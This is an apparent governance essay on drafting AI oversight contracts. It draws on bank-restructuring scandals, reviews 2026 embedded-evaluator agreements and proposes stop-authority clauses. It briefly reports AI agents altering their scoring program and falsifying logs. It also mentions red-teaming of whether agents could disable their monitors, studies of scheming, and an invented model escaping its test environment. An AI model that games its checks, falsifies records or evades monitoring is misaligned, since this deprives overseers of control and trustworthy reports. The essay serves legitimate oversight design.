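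The reviewers found inappropriate treatment in 86 percent of the 207 cases, but this figure includes minor lapses such as failing to explain a fee. In the representative sample, 34 percent of the businesses were clearly not viable when they arrived. Of the rest, 92 percent experienced some inappropriate action, but only 16 percent experienced one that was likely to have caused serious distress. Those businesses made up 11 percent of the whole sample, which corresponds to roughly 650 of the 5,900 businesses that passed through the group.

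The reviewers rejected Tomlinson's most serious charge, finding that RBS had not engineered transfers into the group and that almost all the customers were already in clear difficulty. They blamed a conflict of interest that the bank never properly managed. Staff appraisals gave the most weight to "incremental income", meaning extra fees, higher interest and future gains from customers. Managers had wide discretion over what to charge and sometimes used it to push a customer towards the bank's preferred course. Under legal guidance from March 2011, they were supposed to set out a clear rationale for each pricing decision, but in most of the sampled cases they didn't. RBS rejected many of the review's conclusions, though it admitted that it had not always met its own standards.

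The bank's property arm, West Register, made the conflict worse. It bought buildings from distressed customers, usually through insolvency proceedings, while the restructuring group was supposed to be helping those customers recover. In 30 of the 207 cases, the group improperly shared information with West Register. In at least six of the 15 cases where West Register bought something, West Register had already helped plan how to handle the customer. The reviewers found no case in which a West Register purchase by itself had cost the customer money, but thought its presence made staff less interested in rescuing the business. An AI overseer that also sold safety testing, or advised an investor in a rival, would have a similar conflict of interest even if every decision were honest.

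Customers' complaints achieved little. Staff had an objective of "zero justifiable complaints", which gave them a reason not to record complaints. Customers expressed dissatisfaction in 125 of the sampled cases, and the bank mishandled 52 of those. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court, was open only to firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €2 million. RBS eventually set up a compensation scheme in which a retired High Court judge heard appeals, but he could not consider claims for knock-on losses.

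The regulator took no action against RBS or its managers. The Financial Conduct Authority (2019) explained that lending to businesses was largely unregulated, so contract law alone governed how the bank treated these customers. The regulator's rule that firms must treat customers fairly did not apply, and although RBS had voluntarily adopted it as policy, the regulator could not fine the bank for falling short. The regulator could have banned individuals as unfit, but it found no evidence that senior managers were dishonest. It also doubted that it could prove incompetence when no rules had defined competent conduct at the time. Members of Parliament criticized the report, as the title of Financial Reporter's *MPs slam FCA's 'whitewash' final report into RBS GRG scandal* suggests.

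The regulator's reasoning is uncomfortable but probably right, and it applies directly to private oversight contracts. If a contract lets an overseer act "at its discretion" without specifying how it should use that discretion, a developer that feels mistreated may find that no outside body has a standard to apply. An overseer may face the same problem if the developer promised "reasonable cooperation" without specifying what that included.

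### HBOS Reading

At another British bank, the use of credit to pressure customers was criminal. Lynden Scourfield ran the Reading office that dealt with struggling business customers of Bank of Scotland, part of the HBOS group. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2019), he required many of these customers to appoint and pay a consultancy, Quayside Corporate Services, if they wanted the bank's continued support.

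People from Quayside typically became directors of the businesses, and one person connected with the firm sat on the boards of about 45 companies. Quayside then asked the bank for new loans to pay for its turnaround plans, and Scourfield approved them, sometimes beyond his authority and beyond what the customer could repay. In return he received money, holidays and prostitutes. The Irish Times' *Bank of Scotland fined £45m over failure to report fraud suspicions* reports that Quayside took huge fees and in some cases took over the businesses for its own benefit.

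The fraud began around 2003, and Scourfield resigned in April 2007. The month before, he was personally managing 25 customers who owed £274 million, more than a third of his office's lending. The bank later estimated its losses at £245 million. In 2017 courts sentenced six people to a total of nearly 48 years in prison. By May 2019 the bank's new owner, Lloyds, had offered £93 million in compensation to people connected with 71 businesses, most of it for distress and inconvenience.

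A contract can't stop a determined criminal, but it can make the crime harder. Scourfield could both impose a supplier on a customer and approve the loans that paid for it, and the bank failed to notice him exceeding his lending limits for at least three years. An overseer that can stop a release would have similar leverage over a developer with a finished model and impatient customers. It could hint that the release would go more smoothly if the developer hired a particular testing firm. The contract should therefore let the overseer demand a result, such as 2,000 clean test runs, but never let it dictate whom the developer pays to produce that result.

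The Financial Conduct Authority fined Bank of Scotland £45.5 million for failing to share its suspicions of fraud. The bank's treatment of the customers was again outside the rules, but its duty to be open with the regulator covered unregulated business too. In 2007 the bank told the regulator three times that it had found no evidence of fraud, but internal reports between May 2007 and January 2009 referred to the "Reading fraud". After the Reading convictions, the Financial Conduct Authority also had the evidence to ban four people from the industry, a step it had ruled out in the RBS case for lack of evidence.

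### How common is this?

These cases don't show how often outsiders abuse such powers, because they are known only through complaints loud enough to get the attention of a judge, a journalist or a legislator. The Justice Department used corporate settlement agreements 85 times in the years up to 2008, according to CorpWatch's *30 Former Officials Became Corporate Monitors*, and not every agreement came with a monitor. The 30 former officials in that title show that prosecutors liked to appoint people with backgrounds like their own, but nobody seems to have counted how many did a poor job. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) urged the department to evaluate whether the agreements worked.

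The RBS review is the exception, because most of its cases came from a representative sample. It also allows a rough check on how much complaints overstate harm. Among the potentially viable businesses that had contacted Tomlinson, 28 percent had probably suffered serious distress through the bank's actions, compared with 16 percent in the representative sample. Judging the bank's turnaround unit by its complainants would therefore have overstated the harm by about three quarters. The comparison is shaky because the 28 percent represents at most eight businesses, so chance could explain part of the gap. It also comes from a single bank during a financial crisis, and the reviewers applied their own idea of fair treatment, not a legal test.

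Complaints would also miss monitors who are too lenient. A company with a lazy or friendly monitor has no reason to object, and the public the monitor is meant to protect rarely finds out. AI developers are also much better able to defend themselves than a hotel owner who has pledged a house to the bank. Leniency may well be the more likely problem in an AI oversight contract, and apart from Morford's rule on later employment, little in this history deals with it.

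A drafter doesn't need to know how common each abuse is, though, because most of the clauses that guard against them cost very little.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest in the appointment | Zimmer: a prosecutor chose his former boss | At least three candidates, disclosure of their ties, approval by someone who did not nominate them, and a bar on later employment by the developer |
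| Overseer or its affiliate profits from its decisions | RBS: West Register bought customers' property | No investing in, buying from or selling to the developer, and no sharing its information with anyone who does |
| Open-ended scope | Apple: disputes over the start date and the subjects of interviews | A list of the decisions, records and staff the overseer may examine, with a start date; anything further needs a written amendment |
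| Uncapped fees | Zimmer: a range of $24 million; Apple: hourly billing that its opponents approved | A budget with a ceiling, which neither the overseer nor an opponent of the developer sets alone, plus a reserve for emergencies |
| No usable appeal | Zimmer: complaints went to the official who had chosen the monitor; RBS: staff had a reason not to record complaints | A named neutral person who must rule within a fixed number of days; objections lapse if the developer does not raise them promptly |
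| Pressure through credit | RBS: fees as leverage; HBOS Reading: loans only for customers who hired Quayside | No approval in exchange for payments, shares or the hiring of a named supplier; a second person signs off every condition |
| Discretion without reasons | RBS: managers rarely recorded why they raised prices | Written reasons with each decision, judged against a stated standard; a decision without them lapses after a few days |

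## What current agreements let outside assessors see and publish

In most of those older cases the outsider had the leverage, but an AI developer has leverage over its assessors because it picks them, agrees with them what they will look at, and can remove material from what they publish. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced their first agreements for the embedded evaluators (OpenAI calls them assessors) to whom both chief executives had promised employee-like access. The agreements differ widely in how much an assessor can see and what they can tell the public.

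### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company wants outside evaluators because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of that material would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators study the private material and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

Six employees of the nonprofit METR now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network), according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Excluding customer data may matter more than it seems, because some kinds of misuse show up first in what customers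 do with a model.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is on the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, with the same right to challenge redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

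A right to approve publication is in practice a veto. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says it requires approval only for new evaluators' reviews, while they learn how its models work and the two sides get used to each other. That defence is reasonable for a first review but gets weaker with each later one.

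### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring records, conversations with researchers and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, and other terms vary by assessor.

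Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. It describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can also read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

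Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This clause is useful because it gives OpenAI a reason to grant sensible requests, even though Transluce has no power to insist on them.

The restrictions on Transluce's report are tighter. OpenAI receives it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, so its most worrying result could be one it can't publish. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes there if OpenAI's executives don't settle them. This clause is more valuable than it would be with an ordinary board committee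 because this committee can halt a release.

Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI limits their access to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but it has agreed not to hide data simply because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

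This last promise helps only if someone can check that it is kept. A damaging training log usually contains something proprietary too, and OpenAI could honestly cite the proprietary part. Apollo's main protection is "meta-transparency", its term for a right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and what it could not assess.

METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, still depends on agreement about its scope. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI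 itself concedes that the work is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Goodfire, the fourth assessor, analyses what happens inside models as they train. It shares its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. This arrangement looks more like technical help than outside oversight.

| Assessor | Task and length | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
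| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six staff, announced in October 2026 | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Lowest of three tiers | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their controls; six staff, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold information on three grounds | Two reports; redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
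| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; second assessment not yet agreed | The selected run, with access agreed in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI rules on requests for more | Nothing on internal-only models; redactions of non-public information |
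| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | "Deep access", which neither side has defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is more open on every term. METR sees far more at Anthropic than any assessor sees at OpenAI, but Apollo and Transluce can publish their conclusions without the approval that SecureBio needs.

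### The complaint about "employee-like" access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who thought only two of the four assessors could really talk to staff. She also complained that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Conversations with staff matter, she said, because "they tell you what you're missing".

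Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with a serious worry would therefore have to let OpenAI know about it before discussing it with Apollo. Few engineers would do that, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside collaboration.

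Apollo also can't publish what an employee has told it unless OpenAI confirms the point in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, but the weekend might fall outside the period it has agreed to examine. If OpenAI then declined to attest, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, and a developer could reasonably want the chance to correct an error, but it also lets the company decide whether some true statements become public.

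Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the three dismissed researchers saw the November terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these talks were happening, given that promise. All three have a grievance against the company, but Transluce's description of its own access supports their view. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors. His most important objection is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was one of the main jobs Amodei's plan gave to embedded evaluators.

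OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Anthropic had written in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that nobody had settled what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Those details were also still open for Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator.

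The lack of standards explains why the terms vary but not why OpenAI's are narrow, since the company could have offered what Anthropic had offered a month earlier. There is also a partial standard already, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document its working conditions.

### What happened to earlier reports

METR had tested several versions of these terms before the autumn. It lists five reviews of sections or editions of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reports present Anthropic's argument about how much danger its models pose, and METR checks that argument.

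The review published in May 2026 concerned the risk that AI would automate Anthropic's own research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR read a version of the report with five passages that the public never saw, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised a further update if the final report differed in a way that affected its opinion (METR 2026). Publishing both versions lets readers see what the outside assessor thought before the developer revised its text, and any oversight contract could include the same practice with little extra effort.

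From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In its statement on the redactions, METR said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. It published a table of the important evidence, showing which items it could discuss.

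METR still published a conclusion unfavorable to Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of the August risk report, it wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers could not have established this from the public report alone. METR's statement is also some evidence that a broad redaction right can leave an assessor's conclusions intact while removing most of the support for them.

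In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised, so these redactions don't show how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction right it announced in October.

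McCandlish's safety argument is serious, but it strengthens the case for hiding the cause of a speed-up as that cause becomes more alarming, and the developer makes that judgement about its own secrets. A neutral person with access to the full text could make it instead. Legislators have not been able to do so. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information.

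OpenAI's earlier pilot had weaker publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

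The researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether it is complete or heavily cut. The November terms for Apollo and Transluce fixed this, which is probably the clearest improvement between the two rounds at OpenAI.

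There were good reasons not to publish everything, since a detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade it, and possibly a future model trained on the text. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so the public had only the company's word for them. A contract could fix that by giving the assessor a few days of renewed access to retest each repair.

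Lack of time can limit an assessor as much as secrecy does. A contract that lets an assessor see every log but allows only a week to read them gives much less access in practice than it appears to. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face at first had two days on site at OpenAI, and eventually six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

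### The argument over editorial control

Reuters reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The previous month Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". One of Reuters' anonymous sources said that by 8 October Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

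Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

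A developer's right to redact an assessor's text can amount to a right to approve it, depending on how the contract defines "confidential". Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so if the contract treats all of it as confidential, the developer in effect has editorial control. A list of protected categories, such as model weights, customer records and details of unpatched flaws, would be much safer for the assessor than a general phrase.

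The companies fear that outsiders will carry secrets to rivals. To prevent this, the parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. METR now has agreements with both companies, so such a ban would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organisations. Using observers is a worse idea, because employees are unlikely to speak frankly to an assessor while a colleague watches.

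The fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. In February, METR (2026) had explained that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. Measures like these, along with devices that never leave the developer's premises, help prevent leaks without restricting what an assessor may conclude. Redacting the published report does little to prevent theft, since a thief would go after the assessor's notes.

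### What stop authority would need from these clauses

An overseer with only Transluce's or Apollo's present access could make little use of a power to forbid a release. In the invented case of a model that escaped its test environment in 6 of 400 runs, the overseer had to find those runs before the release date. If it could examine only agreed models and periods, the developer could keep the logs of those runs out of its reach without breaking the contract. The overseer would need access to every model within its authority, including internal ones, and early notice of planned releases. OpenAI and Transluce intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions, but an overseer with authority to stop releases would need that information from the first day.

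The grounds for withholding information would need to change too. If an assessor can only publish, a developer can withhold a document and the assessor can report the refusal. If the document might justify a stop, the developer gains much more by withholding it. The contract therefore has to attach a consequence to missing evidence. The simplest is to treat a release condition as unmet until the overseer, or a neutral expert acting on the overseer's behalf, has seen the evidence for it.

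Private contact with employees matters more when the overseer can stop a release. OpenAI's attestation rule might be tolerable for a published report, but it would make no sense for that decision, because the developer could block it by declining to confirm a fact. The overseer should be free to act on what an engineer says in confidence, at least to impose a short emergency hold while it looks for documents.

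Redactions do less harm here if they apply only to the public version. The developer's board, and whoever hears an appeal, must receive the overseer's full reasons, much as OpenAI's committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The public version can be short, but it should state that a hold exists, which model it covers, the type of risk and whether the developer has redacted anything. The ban on Transluce discussing internal-only models would prevent even this short notice, so a contract with stop authority would need an exception for notices of holds and overrides.

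Such notices also need a deadline. A gap of 72 days between a test and its summary may be acceptable when the developer is repairing a monitor. If the overseer can hold a release for only 14 days, the same gap would mean that the public learned of its objection about two months after the hold ended, possibly with the model already in use. The developer could have two days to propose redactions, after which the overseer would publish the notice without the disputed passages and mark where they were removed.

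## Drafting the power to delay or stop a release

A drafter has few AI rules to copy. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with any binding stop requirement. None of them fully specifies when a stopped system may restart. Railways and aviation have better rules, and Rosenbacke and colleagues have outlined a possible stop authority over AI developers.

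### A supervisor with stop authority

The proposed overseer, called a supervisor, is a team inside each frontier laboratory. It has an employee's access, money from a pooled fund and the authority to halt three actions on a published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). One person holds the authority to halt these actions. That person does not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory cannot dismiss them.

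The supervisor has to escalate before stopping anything. They raise a concern first with a named senior person in the laboratory, then with the board, then with an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The laboratory also publishes a map showing who holds each power and who can override it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues leave most of the rulebook for later. Somebody still has to write:

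- the standard of evidence for a stop, and its maximum length
- the terms of an emergency hold, with any extension reserved for the independent body
- a quick way for the laboratory to appeal
- a published record of every override, with a name and a reason
- a record and review of the supervisor's decisions not to act
- a published list of every limit on the supervisor's access
- fixed terms, declared interests and a cooling-off period for the supervisor's staff

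They also acknowledge that, under their plan, a laboratory facing a stop that could waste years of work might withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't reach. They want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to require supervision as a condition of doing business, but they admit that this will bind only willing laboratories. A drafter can at least block the easiest way out, withdrawal, by making the notice period longer than the longest possible stop, and six months would probably be enough.

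They concede that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" into defining and measuring the trigger. That is true, but moving the discretion is still very useful, because parties who negotiate in advance what counts as an escape don't yet know which model the definition will count against.

The competitive objection is harder to meet, because a stop on training or release binds only the first laboratory to sign. One proposal would let these stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. But every laboratory could then sign at little risk, hoping that the number is never reached, and an agreement among rivals raises the competition-law question again. It seems better to have the emergency hold and the stop on agents outside the sandbox bind a developer from the first day, since they burden it relatively little, and to delay long stops on training until other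 laboratories sign.

The contract also needs a separate panel with technical members who are on call, which the proposal doesn't mention. The proposed independent body has five to seven members who judge laboratories' published answers about who holds control. It does not evaluate models, and it would deliver its first judgements within eight weeks of a deadline. It could not sensibly decide over a weekend whether to extend an emergency stop.

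### Actions and triggers

The three-item list omits ordinary internal use, such as giving a new model to the developer's own engineers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists more actions that a company could delay after a bad review: training, internal deployment, public deployment, releasing the weights and activating new capabilities. Adding autonomous agents to that list covers most of what a drafter would want.

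Stopping a system that is already running is harder than blocking its release. Perez counts at least six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and different companies often control them. If the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already issued may still take effect. The contract should therefore include a shutdown plan that states who shuts down what, in which order, and which logs they must preserve. A badly planned stop can also cause harm. In 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died.

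A trigger can be a number or a judgement. For example, a contract might allow the overseer to act if a model escapes its test environment in more than 1 percent of runs. If the model escapes in 6 of 400 runs, the rate is 1.5 percent and the overseer can act. But if the developer adds 600 easy runs with no escapes, the rate falls to 0.6 percent and the overseer can no longer act. The contract therefore has to fix the set of tests and the counting method before anyone sees a result. It should also base the trigger on the observed rate. Otherwise the developer could argue for weeks that the true rate is below the limit, since six escapes in 400 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.2 percent.

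Numerical limits also give developers a reason to train for the test. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a partial solution from export control, where officials published thresholds such as the bit length of encryption but kept their assessment methods classified. An oversight contract could likewise state the limit of one in a hundred while the test tasks stay secret.

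Numerical triggers cannot cover every risk. In July OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs, and few drafters would have set a numerical limit for that. A judgement-based trigger, such as "the overseer reasonably believes that release would create a serious risk of large-scale cyberattack", can cover risks the drafters did not foresee, but it is also easier to abuse and to challenge. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order to the same effect. A contract should require the overseer to base its judgement on the particular model, and should forbid a second stop on the same evidence.

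Breaching a numerical threshold can justify stopping a release until the developer meets a condition. A trigger based on judgement alone should justify only the emergency hold, unless the panel agrees to a longer one.

### Evidence and the person who decides

Credible evidence, such as a log, a test result or an engineer's confidential account, should be enough for an emergency hold. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator became the last major regulator to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, acting within days of the plane's second crash, on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause.

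An extension should require more than the initial delay. The panel could read the developer's reply and then ask whether the trigger event probably happened. It should not ask whether the model will probably cause a disaster, because a 5 percent chance of a very large loss can easily justify a two-week delay. A contract that demands proof of likely catastrophe would rule out almost every justified stop.

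Someone other than the developer must judge whether the trigger has been met. Perez calls a trigger "self-judging" when the regulated company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and finds this weakness in much of the EU's AI Act. The evidence must also come from raw logs that the overseer can read directly. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to obscure the evidence.

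One named person, with a deputy, should have the power to put a release on hold, since a committee may not be able to meet on a Friday night. Three other people should decide whether to extend the hold, and someone from neither group should hear any appeal.

### What happens if the overseer is silent

A veto lets the developer release the model unless the overseer objects, while an approval rule makes the developer wait for the overseer's consent, even if the overseer never responds. Policymakers disagree about which to choose. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, for a standards body whose review would be voluntary at first, but which models would later have to pass before release in the US. Amodei preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, which could work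 as a veto.

An approval rule is safer if the overseer is overworked, because the release then waits if the overseer hasn't read the log. But the rule is dangerous where no standard exists. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary written during the restrictions of June 2026, argues that officials who don't know what would make a model safe will refuse every time, because they gain nothing by approving it and could be blamed if something goes wrong. An overseer would have the same incentive to refuse.

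Railways solved a similar problem by changing the default after a warning. Ordinarily, a driver with a clear signal kept going. But when a train stalled, its crew placed small explosive charges on the rail behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver whose train set one off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat its absence as a danger signal.

An oversight contract could go further and set defaults that work against whichever side fails to act. If the overseer has had the logs for two weeks and raised no objection, the developer may release the model, but it may not do so if it hasn't handed over the logs. If the panel fails to rule on an extension in time, the emergency hold should lapse, since otherwise the overseer could stop a company indefinitely if the panel never met. To keep members from blocking a ruling by staying away, the contract should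 name substitutes and allow two members to decide.

### Appeal, override and lifting the stop

A stop should stay in force during an appeal, so the appeal must be decided quickly. The person hearing it should consider whether the trigger event happened, whether the evidence met the standard and whether the stop is wider than it needs to be. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the shutdown of Fable 5 partly on the lack of proportionate remedies. The person hearing the appeal should therefore be able to narrow a stop, for instance by letting a model answer questions but not run code. US regulators did something similar in 2023, when Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them a software update, without taking any off the road.

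If the board can override a stop, the stop is only a delay, so the contract must make overriding difficult but not impossible. The board could answer the overseer's findings in writing and then override by a recorded vote. The developer would then wait 48 hours and publish the names of the directors who voted for the override. Company law determines whether a board can give up more power than this. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require two separate approvals for irreversible actions, above all putting a model's weights on the internet. In a contract, this could mean letting the board override only if the appeal judge agrees.

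The developer also has to know how to end the stop. The order grounding the 737 MAX set no date for the aircraft's return, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez recommends that emergency stop orders expire unless someone shows again that they are necessary, and that the orders state who may certify that the conditions for lifting them have been met.

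A condition such as 2,000 new runs without an escape is easy to check, but meeting it gives 95 percent confidence only that the true escape rate is below about 0.15 percent. If customers start 100,000 similar tasks a day, that rate still allows for up to about 150 escapes daily. The contract should set the number of runs according to how widely the developer plans to deploy the model.

The overseer should send its full reasons when it calls the hold. The short public notice can follow two days later, and it should appear even if the hold has lapsed by then. Otherwise the overseer and the developer could settle every objection privately within 72 hours, and nobody else would learn that the overseer had objected.

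### The timetable of an invented release

Suppose the contract allows a 72-hour emergency hold, one 14-day extension and an appeal lasting up to five days. The developer plans to release its model at 9:00 on Monday 1 March.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 15 February | The developer gives notice of the release and begins handing over its test logs |
| Friday 26 February, 9:00 | The overseer finds the 6 escapes in 400 runs, calls the hold and sends its reasons to the developer and the panel |
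| Saturday 27 February, 9:00 | The developer replies that the test was badly built |
| Sunday 28 February, 9:00 | The overseer publishes a short notice of the hold |
| Monday 1 March, 8:00 | An hour before the hold lapses, the panel extends it by 14 days and asks for 2,000 clean runs in a test environment that both sides have checked |
| Wednesday 3 March, 9:00 | The developer appeals |
| Monday 8 March, 9:00 | The appeal judge upholds the stop |
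| Sunday 14 March | The developer completes the 2,000 runs without an escape, and the overseer confirms the result |
| Monday 15 March, 9:00 | The extension ends and the developer releases the model |

The stop delays the release by 14 days. The 72-hour hold adds no delay because it ran before the planned release date, and the appeal adds none because it ran during the extension. Winning the appeal on 8 March would have saved the developer a week.

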